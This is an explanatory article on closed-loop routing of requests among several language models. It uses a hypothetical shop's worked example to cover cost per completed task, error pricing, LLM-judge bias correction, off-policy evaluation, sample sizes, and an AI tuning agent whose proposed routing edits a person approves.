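# Closed-loop model routing: AI agents that propose changes, people who approve them

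## What is model routing, and what does closing the loop add?

Model routing means choosing which of several AI models will answer each request to a software service. A shop's customer-service assistant might send a question about a parcel to a small, cheap model and a disputed refund to a large, expensive one. Customers see a single assistant, but a program called a router compares each request with written rules and forwards it to the model they specify. Those rules need revising as models, prices and customers change. In closed-loop model routing, an AI agent drafts the revisions based on records of what the answers cost and how often they were right, and a person decides whether each revision takes effect.

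Price is the most obvious reason to use more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored the largest, Sol, at 59 on its general intelligence index, the mid-sized Terra at 55 and the small Luna at 51. Sol cost $1.04 per test task, Terra about half of that and Luna about a fifth. A service that sends everything to Sol therefore pays roughly five times Luna's price for an eight-point lead that may make no difference on easy questions.

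Prices per token vary about tenfold across the market, according to *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A token is a fragment of a word, and providers bill by the token. The paper defines the routing problem as choosing the model that gives the best response within limits on cost and delay. Price is only one factor. A hospital may have to keep patient data on its own machines, and a company that buys from several providers can keep operating when one of them fails.

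More models do not always help, though. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published four days after its first results, reported that for any setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol was more capable for the same money or as capable for less. A company whose rules sent medium questions to Terra, the medium model, would have been overpaying from the start, at least by that index. It would have had to test its own customers' questions to learn whether the same held for them.

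### The routing file

Engineers can bury routing rules in an application's program code, but a separate file is easier to change and to undo. A routing file is a versioned configuration that lists which requests go to which model. A simple one, in no particular vendor's format, might look like this:

```yaml
version: 12
classes:
  order_status: { topic: "where is my order", min_confidence: 0.80 }
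  refund:       { topic: "money back",        min_confidence: 0.80 }
routes:
  order_status: { model: A, fallback: C }
  refund:       { model: C, fallback: A }
  other:        { model: A, fallback: C }
fallback_after: { seconds: 8, errors: 2 }
```

The `classes` section defines request classes, which are groups of similar requests that share a route. A small classifier gives each request a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. A request joins a class if it scores 0.80 or higher, and falls under `other` if it reaches that score for neither class. The `routes` section names the model for each class and a fallback, the model that takes over when the usual one fails. The last line defines failure as eight seconds without an answer, or two errors.

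The threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. If someone lowers it to 0.60, more requests count as order-status questions, including some complaints that only mention an order. Model A then receives harder questions under the same label, so last month's accuracy figure no longer applies to the class.

Production formats put more layers between the request and the model. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, released version 0.3 of its router in June 2026. Its configuration starts from signals, such as the topic of a request, its length, or whether the user has just rephrased an earlier question. It can combine signals into a score and divide the score range into named bands. In the project's sample, a difficulty score of 0.20 or less puts a support request into a band called `support_fast`, and 0.45 or more puts it into `support_escalated`.

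That sample also illustrates how hard these files are to check by eye. Its two inputs have a weight of 0.18 each. If the score is a plain weighted sum of values between 0 and 1, it can never exceed 0.36, so no request would reach the escalated band. A full file would presumably have more inputs than a sample in a blog post, but a live rule with the same fault would look just as reasonable.

### A worked case: order-status questions

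In a hypothetical example, an online shop's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, 600,000 of them from customers asking where their order is. Model A, the incumbent, answers these now. Model B is the candidate to replace it.

| | Model A (incumbent) | Model B (candidate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | $0.020 | $0.004 | −$0.016 |
| Cost per month | $12,000 | $2,400 | −$9,600 |
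| Accuracy | 94% | 93% | −1 point |
| Wrong answers per month | 36,000 | 42,000 | +6,000 |

Moving the questions to model B saves $9,600 a month and adds 6,000 wrong answers, a saving of $1.60 for each extra wrong answer. The cost per question gives the same figure. If a wrong answer costs the shop *w* dollars, a question costs 0.020 + 0.06*w* dollars with model A and 0.004 + 0.07*w* dollars with model B, and the two are equal when *w* is 1.60.

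The choice therefore depends on the cost of a wrong answer, which isn't in the table and which someone at the shop has to estimate. A customer who gets the wrong delivery day and asks again may cost the shop a few cents. One who phones the support desk may cost several dollars, and in that case the cheaper model is more expensive overall. The one-point gap in accuracy could also be due to chance if the test sample was small.

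### Why the rules go stale

Suppose the shop settles all this and writes a good rule. It can still become a bad rule without anyone touching it.

Prices are the first thing to change. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), three weeks after introducing the models (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The new prices per million tokens are $2 for input and $12 for output with Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 with Luna (Constellation Research, *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*). Based on the percentage cuts, Terra cost two and a half times as much as Luna before the change and ten times as much after it, so any routing rule that weighed one against the other needed review that day.

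A price cut can also remove the reason for a switch. Suppose the shop moves its questions to model B, and model A's provider then lowers its price by 80%. Model A now costs $0.004 an answer, the same as model B, so the shop no longer saves money by using model B but still gets the 6,000 extra wrong answers.

New models have the same effect. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, gives two examples from September 2026. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 for a million tokens of input and $20 for a million of output, a fifth less than Opus 5 had cost two months earlier. A week later it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same price per token as its predecessor, but Anthropic says the new model costs up to 30% less per task. Published prices don't show that second change, so a routing file needs figures for cost per answer.

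In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *The plunging price of thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. It found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news account, Epoch took the cheapest model that could reach each score at each moment and counted all the tokens it used. One score on a test of doctoral-level science cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

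The shop should expect to save less than that rate implies. Epoch's method assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and Epoch accepts that real users don't do this and so save less. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly as time passes. Thoughtworks gives Epoch's figures as a fall of 66% a quarter when the level first appears and 32% a quarter two years later. Looking up a parcel does not need the newest abilities, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. It compounds to a little under a fivefold fall each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study by other researchers, put the general decline at 5 to 10 times a year. Benchmark questions also differ from customers' questions. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the science test behind Epoch's headline example does not cover everything models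 do.

The prices companies pay have fallen more slowly still. Fortune (2026) reported, using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. At Epoch's rate, it would have fallen about 72% over two quarters. Ramp's average also changes when customers switch to a more or less capable model, so the difference can't be treated as money lost to stale rules. Businesses do seem to be switching, as the share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

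A change in traffic is harder to notice, because no provider announces it. Suppose model B gets 95% of simple parcel look-ups right but only 75% of questions about missing parcels. If missing parcels make up a tenth of the order-status class, its accuracy for the class is 93%. If a courier strike raises that share to three tenths, accuracy drops to 89%, and the same model under the same rule gives 24,000 more wrong answers a month.

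### The fast loop and the slow loop

A service that routes requests and also revises its routing rules runs two loops. The fast loop runs once for every request and leaves the rules unchanged. The router classifies the request, looks up the route, forwards the request and records what happened. Liu and colleagues report that simple checks such as keyword matching take under a millisecond, while checks that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds.

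The slow loop runs over days or weeks and uses the records of many thousands of requests to produce a new version of the rules. The loop is closed when measurements of the results routinely feed into the next version. It is not closed if an engineer writes a routing file and doesn't open it again until the finance department complains.

Liu and colleagues describe the idea in the language of control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves. The live routing pipeline is the thing under control, measurements of the responses act as sensors, and a separate controller adjusts the rules:

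$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + \eta \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(r, m^*(r;\theta^{(t)}))\right]$$

In this formula, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the rules, *r* for a request, *m\** for the model the rules select for it, *Q* for the quality of the answer and η for the size of each step. Each step makes the small change to the numbers that would most raise average quality, and then the process repeats.

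The formula leaves out price, so a shop that applied it as written would drift towards whichever model answered best, however expensive. To account for price, the shop would have to replace *Q* with quality minus cost, which again raises the question of how to price a wrong answer. The formula also has no role for a person. Each step takes effect once the controller has computed it, as in routers that learn online.

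In a loop with human approval, a person decides whether the calculated changes become the new rules. The vLLM project aims for a similar separation. Its *Beyond a Single Model* proposes learning from production records "without letting the hot path silently rewrite policy", where the hot path is the fast loop, and releasing improvements in a form that people can review and reverse. The proposal includes no measurements of how well this works. Version 0.3 of the router already has some of the necessary features. It stores replay records and lets operators put a version of the rules into a trial state, activate it or revert it.

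The separation makes bad answers easier to trace, even before anyone reviews a change. If the fast loop could edit its own rules, two identical questions asked a minute apart might go to different models, and an engineer investigating a bad answer would struggle to tell which rule had produced it. With numbered versions of the rules, the engineer can look that up.

The argument for having an agent draft the edits is mostly that it saves labour. Thoughtworks argues that companies cannot keep testing several models on dozens of tasks by hand, several times a year. The number of tests supports this, since five models, forty request classes and four reviews a year make 800 comparisons. However, this is a reason to automate the tests, and a company could do that while an engineer still writes the edits.

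### One turn of the slow loop

At the shop, a turn of the loop begins with measurement. The router records each order-status question, along with the model that answered it, the cost and the version of the routing file, and the shop grades a sample of the answers. All these records concern model A, because version 12 sends every order-status question to that model. To find out how model B would do, the shop has to replay recorded questions, running them through model B and grading those answers too.

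The tuning agent, the AI program that proposes changes to the routing file, then reads the results. It is separate from the assistant that talks to customers. It drafts a one-line edit that would route `order_status` to model B, with model A as the fallback. The proposal includes the evidence for the edit and does not yet change anything for customers.

The proposal next goes to an approval gate, where software first checks that the edited file is valid, that the shop allows model B to handle customer data, and that accuracy falls by no more than a preset limit. A person then accepts or rejects the edit. They must judge whether saving $1.60 justifies an extra wrong answer, and they may know things that the records omit, such as a courier strike due next week.

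If the answer is yes, the shop can still release the change gradually. In a shadow run, model B answers live questions, but customers still see model A's answers. In a canary release, a small share of customers get model B's answers. A 5% canary covers 30,000 questions a month and, if the estimates hold, adds 300 wrong answers a month, compared with 6,000 for the full switch. If the results are disappointing, a rollback restores version 12.

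The shop then measures again, using answers that customers have received. If model B is right 91% of the time instead of 93%, the full switch would add 18,000 wrong answers a month while saving the same $9,600, or about 53 cents per added wrong answer. The person who accepted the edit when it saved $1.60 per added wrong answer might well refuse it at 53 cents, and the agent could next propose putting model A back.

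## What must be measured before a cheaper model can replace a dearer one?

The shop's case for model B rests on two assumed figures from the worked example: a saving of $0.016 per question and a loss of one point of accuracy. The shop can calculate the saving from its bills if it includes the right costs. The loss of accuracy is much harder to measure, because most records of live traffic don't show whether an answer was right, and none show how model B would have answered a question that went to model A.

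### Cost per completed task

Providers publish prices per token, so buyers tend to compare models that way, but the comparison often misleads them. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the listed prices of eight reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, with what the models actually cost on nine sets of test questions. In 55 of 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks. In a later version of the paper, with twelve tasks, the share of reversals was 32%.

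Most of the reversals come from thinking tokens, the hidden working that providers bill as output. When Chen and colleagues left these tokens out of the bill, 70% of the reversals disappeared. On one contest mathematics problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600.

Newer models show the same pattern. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, lists what each model cost on the same 1,378 items. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $1.20 per million output tokens and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite costs $2.50, but running all the items cost $8.67 with DeepSeek and $0.73 with Gemini, which produced no hidden thinking. Parcel look-ups probably carry less of this risk than puzzles. In the first version of the price study, the reversal rate was lowest on open-ended chat, at 11%.

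Even the price per token can depend on who runs the model. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports that suppliers on one marketplace billed between $0.17 and $0.60 per million output tokens for the open model gpt-oss-120b. The cost of a call can also depend on its settings. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 mathematics problems, both with reasoning effort set to high and with the setting omitted. Anthropic documents high as the default, so the two should have behaved alike, but the explicit setting cost about a cent, or 15%, more per call. The explicit call always entered the queue first, which may have contributed to the difference. Either way, the shop's records should include the provider and settings along with the model's name.

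The remedy is to compare models by measured cost. *Switchcraft* (2026), which routes requests that require a model to call other software, breaks ties between models by their measured dollar cost per query. This reverses the order of its two cheapest models, because Qwen-3.5-9B has a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but costs 29% more per query.

One query may still not finish the customer's task. The shop needs the cost per completed task, which is everything it spends on a group of tasks divided by the number it completes:

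$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{first calls} + \text{retries} + \text{escalations}}{\text{tasks completed}}$$

Suppose model B times out on 10% of order-status questions and model A answers those as the fallback. If the provider bills for the abandoned calls, the average question costs 0.004 + 0.10 × 0.020 = $0.006, which is 50% more than the table showed, and the monthly saving falls from $9,600 to $8,400. Escalations to people cost far more, at $4 for each conversation with a member of staff. If model B escalates an extra 0.4% of questions, or 2,400 a month, the staff cost cancels the whole $9,600 saving.

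*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines a stricter version, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. That gives $0.0213 per correct answer for model A and $0.0043 for model B. The formula suits tasks where someone notices a failure and tries again, such as code that must pass a test. A customer who gets the wrong delivery day doesn't know it's wrong and so doesn't retry. Dividing by accuracy therefore adds almost nothing for model B's errors, and the shop has to add the cost of wrong answers separately.

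Measuring costs also takes a decent sample of calls, because a few long answers can make up much of the bill. In Moon's runs with the setting left out, the median call cost 4 cents, the mean was 7 cents and the most expensive call cost 53 cents. The shop should therefore compare mean costs, which are easy to calculate because it receives a bill for every call.

### What an error may cost

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a price on each error and add it to the cost of the answer. They also price delay, which the shop can ignore if both models reply quickly. Their method turns the shop's break-even of $1.60 into a general rule. If *c* is the cost of an answer, *e* the error rate and *w* the cost of a wrong answer, model B is the better choice when

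$$c_B + w\,e_B < c_A + w\,e_A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w < \frac{c_A - c_B}{e_B - e_A} = \frac{0.016}{0.01} = \$1.60$$

The limit doubles to $3.20 if the true accuracy gap is half a point, and drops to $0.80 if the gap is two points.

To estimate *w*, the shop can copy the method that Zellinger and Thomson apply to medical diagnosis. They multiply the cost of a malpractice suit, about $500,000, by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333 per error. The shop's equivalent of a lawsuit is a $5 phone call. If one wrong answer in four leads to a call, an error costs $1.25 and the move saves money, but if it's one in three, an error costs $1.67 and the move loses money. The shop would have to match wrong answers to later calls to find out which rate is closer to its own, and the estimate would still omit customers who don't call but shop elsewhere next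 time.

The two researchers conclude that companies should usually deploy the most powerful model they can get, since errors in meaningful work cost more than the model does. In their tests on difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were already worth their extra cost when an error cost one cent. That advice needs checking before it is applied to order-status questions. A stronger model can be much more accurate on hard mathematics, which lowers the error cost at which it breaks even. The shop's accuracy gap is one point, which puts its break-even at 160 times the one-cent level.

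### Right route, right answer

In a routed service, "accuracy" can mean two things. Routing correctness is the share of requests that went where the rules intended. Answer quality is the share of answers that were right. Each combination calls for a different repair:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Request went where the rules intended** | Nothing to repair | The rule names too weak a model, or the question was too hard for any |
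| **Request went elsewhere** | Possibly wasted money | The classifier or its threshold may be at fault |

A test by the software company Red Hat, published in June 2026, measured only routing correctness. The vLLM router sorted 204 requests into four tiers of difficulty by comparing each with example requests, and placed 164 (80%) correctly. It tended to overrate the difficulty of long, detailed requests, and so sent medium requests to the more expensive tier above. After training on 805 further examples, it placed 201 (98.5%) correctly.

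Red Hat had no labelled requests from real customers, so it used language models to expand 48 handwritten examples into both the training set and the test set. The figure would probably be lower than 98.5% on real traffic. A medium request sent to a stronger model than it needs most likely gets a good answer at too high a price, so the 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of users got bad answers.

The vLLM project has planned a tool for testing routing decisions in isolation. Its development ticket from July 2026, *add a decision-level routing evaluation harness*, was still open at the start of August. The harness would load a routing file and a set of requests, each labelled with its correct route, and report every request routed differently. Where possible, it would do this without calling the models. According to the ticket, existing tests check either the signals that feed a decision or the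 final answer, but none checks the decision separately. The project wants the harness partly as a guardrail for agents that tune routing files.

Such a harness would catch a badly lowered confidence threshold at the shop, because the report would list the complaints that were now misclassified as order-status questions. The harness makes no paid model calls, so the shop could run it on every proposal. It would not help the shop decide whether to switch from model A to model B. It would confirm that order-status questions now go to model B, as the new file specifies, but it would not test how well model B answers them.

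### Why silence is not a good grade

The easiest evidence to collect about answers is already in the logs, which show whether the web server returned a success code and whether the customer complained. According to another vLLM project ticket from 2026, on learning from request outcomes, neither a success code nor the absence of a complaint is sufficient evidence of quality. A success code means only that a response arrived. A customer wrongly told "your parcel arrives on Tuesday" has no reason to object before Tuesday evening, and may then telephone or give up without returning to the chat.

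Suppose customers complain about one wrong answer in ten. Model A's 36,000 wrong answers a month would produce 3,600 complaints, and model B's 42,000 would produce 4,200. A company that counts every answer without a complaint as correct would record accuracies of 99.4% and 99.3%, so the measured gap would be a tenth of a point instead of one point. If model B's mistakes are also more convincing, and customers complain about only one in twelve, it would draw 3,500 complaints and look like the better model.

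Ratings have the same weakness, because the customers who leave them aren't typical. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats an absent rating as missing data. It estimates how likely each user was to leave a rating and gives more weight to ratings from users who rarely leave one. This helps only to the extent that the estimate is right. For order-status questions, the shop can do better by checking the answer against the courier's record a few days later. For most other request classes, a person or a model has to read the answers.

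### When a language model does the grading

People are slow and expensive graders, so many companies use an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers as right or wrong. Judges make mistakes of two kinds. They fail some right answers and pass some wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these mistakes distort a score:

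$$\text{share passed} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\times\text{true accuracy} + (1 - q_0)$$

Here *q*₁ is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a judge passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, the multiplier is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. Model A, at 94% true accuracy, then scores 90.5%, and model B, at 93%, scores 89.75%, so the one-point gap between them shrinks to 0.75 points. If the judge failed only 20% of wrong answers, the multiplier would be 0.15 and the gap would shrink to 0.15 points.

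The shop can undo the distortion if it knows *q*₁ and *q*₀. It has people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, estimates both figures, and solves the equation for true accuracy:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{share passed} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For model A that gives (0.905 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.94, as it should. But the human sample has to be large. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the formula of Lee and colleagues leaves a 95% interval of about four points either side of 94%, however many answers the judge has graded. A random sample of model A's answers would need about 3,300 answers to contain 200 wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the multiplier is near zero, because dividing by it then magnifies any error in the two rates.

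Much of that uncertainty cancels when the shop needs only the gap between two models and corrects both scores with the same rates. But this assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which may not be true. Suppose it fails 80% of model A's wrong answers but only 60% of model B's, because model B's sound more plausible. Model B then scores 91.15% and overtakes model A. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns of such inversions and proposes checking a small sample of each model's answers against human grades. Mistakes about right answers can distort the gap more, because there are so many right answers. If the judge penalizes model B's style and passes 93% of its right answers, compared with 95% of model A's, the one-point gap appears as 2.6 points.

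Grading by fixed rules avoids a judge's preferences, but the rules can be wrong too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed the rule for extracting the final number from a model's written solutions to school mathematics problems. Measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57% on the same solutions.

### The answers nobody recorded

All of this requires answers from model B to grade, but the shop's logs under version 12 of the routing file contain none. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as usual for routing data, where each query goes to one model and its outcome under the others is not observed.

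If the incumbent file had left some of the choice to chance, the logs would be enough. The method is called inverse-propensity estimation, and the propensity is the probability with which the file chose the model that answered:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(m_i \mid x_i)}{p(m_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Model *mᵢ* answered request *xᵢ*, one of *n* recorded requests, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. The incumbent file routed the request to that model with probability *p*, and the candidate file would do so with probability *π*. The result estimates how accurate the candidate file would have been on the same traffic.

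Suppose the shop had sent a random 5% of its 600,000 order-status questions to model B, and 27,900 of those 30,000 answers were right. The candidate file sends everything to model B, so *π* is 1 for model B's answers and 0 for model A's. Each of model B's answers counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar questions that went to model A. Model B's estimated accuracy on all the questions is 20 × 27,900 / 600,000, or 93%.

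Under version 12, *p* is 0 for model B, so the weight 1 / *p* is undefined and there are no answers to weight. A program that adds up the logged records would report an accuracy of zero for model B. Logging more questions under the same file would not help. The method also fails in part when only some questions had a chance of reaching model B. If the file sent it only short questions, the logs cannot show how it handles long ones. A third vLLM project ticket, on training routers from past sessions, proposes accepting such estimates only where the propensities and the coverage of the data are good enough, and giving no result elsewhere.

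The shop can fill the gap in three ways:

| | Where model B's answers come from | Who sees them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay** | Recorded questions | Graders | Customers' reactions are missing, and old data may have changed |
| **Shadow run** | Live questions, alongside model A | Graders | Customers' reactions are missing, and the shop pays for two answers |
| **Exploration** | A random share of live questions | Customers | Some customers get worse answers |

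The obvious first step is to replay old questions through model B. At $0.004 an answer, 7,500 questions cost $30 before grading. The shop must also have stored what its parcel database returned at the time, or model B will report today's location for a question from last month. A shadow run avoids that problem because both models see the same live data. Future AGI's *Evaluating LLM Routing Policies in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells routing tools, recommends scoring both answers by the same standard and points out that the copied traffic costs money. If the live assistant can issue refunds, the shop must disable that ability in the shadow copy.

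According to *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a company can regenerate answers from any model at will, but it needs a small randomised experiment to get unbiased data on what customers do next. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix runs such an experiment when it chooses artwork for its films and series. Netflix uses a random policy for a small fraction of its traffic and logs the exact probability of each choice. It then uses those records to compare new selection models without a separate live trial of each.

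Exploration can be small. Sending 1.25% of order-status questions to model B would produce 7,500 answers in a month and, if model B is one point worse, 75 extra wrong ones. If model B were right only 60% of the time, there would be 2,550 extra wrong answers, which is a good reason to replay first. A smaller random share protects customers but makes the estimate noisier, since at 1% each answer counts 100 times. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that how a company spreads its random choices greatly affects accuracy. An even spread over many options wastes most of the data on options that the candidate would never pick.

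Replay works for single questions, because the question doesn't depend on which model answers it, but it fails for tasks with many steps. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this on AI agents that repair software. The experiment stopped an agent partway through a repair, rebuilt its working environment, and let a different model continue. For comparison, the original model also continued from the same point. When the swap came early, about three quarters of the runs left the recorded path at the next action, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after the swap still applied. Predictions based on replay were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success.

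Five cases is very few, and the study's two small models solved at most 3% of the problems, so the study gives little evidence of how often replay would pick the wrong model. The evidence that paths diverge is much stronger because it comes from over 700 branches. For the shop, replay is safe for a parcel look-up but not for a missing-parcel claim, because the customer's second message in a claim depends on the assistant's first reply.

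Inverse-propensity weights don't work well for long tasks either, because the probabilities of the choices at each step multiply. If the shop picked a model by coin toss at each of ten steps, only one task in 1,024 would go to model B throughout. The shop would do better to toss the coin once per conversation and keep the same model to the end. Switching models mid-session also carries risks, and the vLLM project has proposed a benchmark for when a router may explore in agent sessions and when it must keep the same model.

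### How many graded answers are enough?

If a team grades 200 answers from each model and finds no statistically significant difference, that is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. A test of that size would miss a drop from 94% to 89% more often than not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says that a non-significant result is equally consistent with equivalence and with a lack of data. To claim that the cheaper model is good enough, the team has to start by assuming that it isn't and then show that the data contradict that assumption.

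It first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as "as good", and does so before seeing any results. It then grades answers and calculates a range for the true loss. Model B passes if the whole range lies below the margin. With a one-sided 5% test, a model whose true loss equals the margin passes one time in twenty. With 80% power, a model that deserves to pass does so four times in five. When different questions go to each model, the number of graded answers needed per model is

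$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\left[a_A(1-a_A) + a_B(1-a_B)\right]}{(\text{margin} - \text{true loss})^2}$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% test and the 80% power. The accuracies of the two models are *a*_A and *a*_B. With a 2-point margin and both models at 94%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1128 / 0.0004, or about 1,750. If model B's true accuracy is 93%, the denominator falls to 0.0001 and the result rises to about 7,500.

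| True loss with model B | Graded answers per model, different questions | Graded answers per model, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,750 | 770 |
| 0.5 points | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 7,500 | 3,100 |
| 1.5 points | 31,000 | 12,300 |

The last column applies when both models answer the same questions, as in a replay or a shadow run. It assumes that exactly one model is right on 5% of them. Singh shows that this rate of disagreement, rather than the difficulty of the questions, determines how many answers a paired test needs. Across 1,707 published comparisons between compressed language models and their originals, pairing cut the number of answers needed to about a quarter. Models A and B are separate models rather than two versions of one, so they may disagree more often and the shop may gain less from pairing.

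Disagreement between the two models is worth recording separately from their accuracy. A one-point loss in accuracy could mean that 3% of customers get a right answer where they would have got a wrong one, while 4% get the reverse. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they still got different questions right. If the questions that model B newly gets wrong are mostly about missing parcels, where mistakes are expensive, average accuracy won't show it.

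LLM judges and repeat customers both increase the sample size needed. The judge with a multiplier of 0.75 also shrinks the 2-point margin to 1.5 points, and its mistakes add noise, so the requirement rises from 1,750 answers to about 4,700, even if the shop knows the judge's error rates exactly. Three questions from one customer about the same parcel are not three independent tests. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for such clusters. By the standard rule of thumb, three questions per customer with a correlation of 0.2 between them raise the requirement by 40%, from 7,500 to 10,500.

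Two recent papers set the margin at 2 points largely because their tests couldn't resolve much smaller differences. *CoVeR* (2026), which studies when to check an AI system's search results, fixed that margin before its main run, and its results on one dataset were inconclusive at a 1-point margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, but recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a review.

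The shop should set its margin at the break-even point, which is the saving per question divided by the cost of an error. The saving is $0.016 per question, so a 2-point margin fits an error cost of $0.80. At the $1.25 estimated from phone calls, the margin should be 1.28 points. If model B is truly one point less accurate, it should pass, but showing that the drop is within the margin would take about 96,000 graded answers from each model if the two models answered different questions.

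That much grading is hard to justify. At this error cost, the switch would earn the shop $2,100 a month, while human grading at 50 cents an answer would cost $96,000, nearly four years of the gain. When the true loss is close to the break-even point, a wrong choice costs much less than the grading needed to avoid it. The shop could reasonably settle for a smaller test that rules out a serious loss, as long as whoever approves the switch knows that the test doesn't rule out smaller ones.

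## How does an agent turn measurements into a proposal?

Once the shop has graded answers from all its models, the tuning agent can arrange the results by request class. The table below extends the shop's example with assumed figures for its other two classes and for model C, the strongest and most expensive of the three. Bold marks the model that version 12 of the routing file uses.

| Request class | Requests a month | Model A, $0.020 an answer | Model B, $0.004 an answer | Model C, $0.060 an answer |
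|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order_status` | 600,000 | **94%** | 93% | 95% |
| `refund` | 100,000 | 88% | 80% | **94%** |
| `other` | 300,000 | **90%** | 86% | 93% |

Version 12 costs $24,000 a month and gives 72,000 wrong answers. Order-status questions account for half of both, so the agent starts with them. It drafts candidate edits, which might switch those questions to a different model, move a threshold, change a fallback or reword a prompt. It replays recorded requests through each candidate, discards any that break one of the shop's limits, and writes up the best of those left for a person to review.

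None of this involves live traffic. *ReForge* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for video streaming, in which a language model writes a policy for choosing among five programs that set picture quality. While writing the policy, the model has access only to measurements from training data. The finished policy runs as ordinary code, with no further calls to the language model.

### The cheapest file that meets the floors

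The shop wants the lowest bill that keeps accuracy acceptable. Suppose class *g* receives *n* requests a month and the file sends them to model *m*, at a cost of *c* per answer and with accuracy *a*. The shop also sets a floor *f*, the lowest accuracy it will accept for that class. The agent then has to solve

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_g n_g\, c_{g,m_g} \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{g,m_g} \ge f_g \ \text{ for every class } g$$

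Each term of the sum and each floor involves the model for only one class, so the agent can choose the cheapest model that meets the floor for each class separately. Five models and forty classes allow about 9 × 10²⁷ different routing files, but the agent needs to look up only 200 pairs of cost and accuracy.

Suppose the floors are 92% for order status, 93% for refunds and 89% for everything else. Model B is the cheapest that passes for order status, model C is the only one that passes for refunds, and model A remains the cheapest for the rest. The bill falls by $9,600, all from one edit.

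Researchers often set a single floor for the whole service instead. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) minimises average cost subject to a floor on average quality, typically 95–99% of what the strongest model would achieve on the same traffic. The agent then has to decide which classes can be less accurate, since only the average must stay above the floor. If the shop required only an average accuracy of 91.5%, the cheapest file would send order-status questions to model B and refunds to model A. It would save $13,600 and average 91.6%, but accuracy on refunds would drop from 94% to 88%.

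The usual method for this version puts a price λ on every wrong answer and adjusts the price until the average meets the floor:

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_g n_g \left[\, c_{g,m_g} + \lambda\,(1 - a_{g,m_g}) \right]$$

Once the price per wrong answer is fixed, the agent can again choose a model for each class separately. A price of $0.50 gives the file just described. At $1, refunds return to model C, because moving them to model A saves only $0.67 for each extra wrong answer. At $2, order-status questions also return to model A, and the `other` class moves up to model C. *OmniRouter* (2025) raises its price whenever average quality is below the floor. *PROTEUS* (2026) does the same while training a router, and lowers the price when accuracy exceeds the target.

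The price λ is the same as *w*, the cost of an error. With a single price, a wrongly refused refund counts as much as a wrong delivery day, and few shops would agree with that. Separate floors avoid this problem and are easier for a reviewer to check, so they seem the better default, even though they sometimes miss savings.

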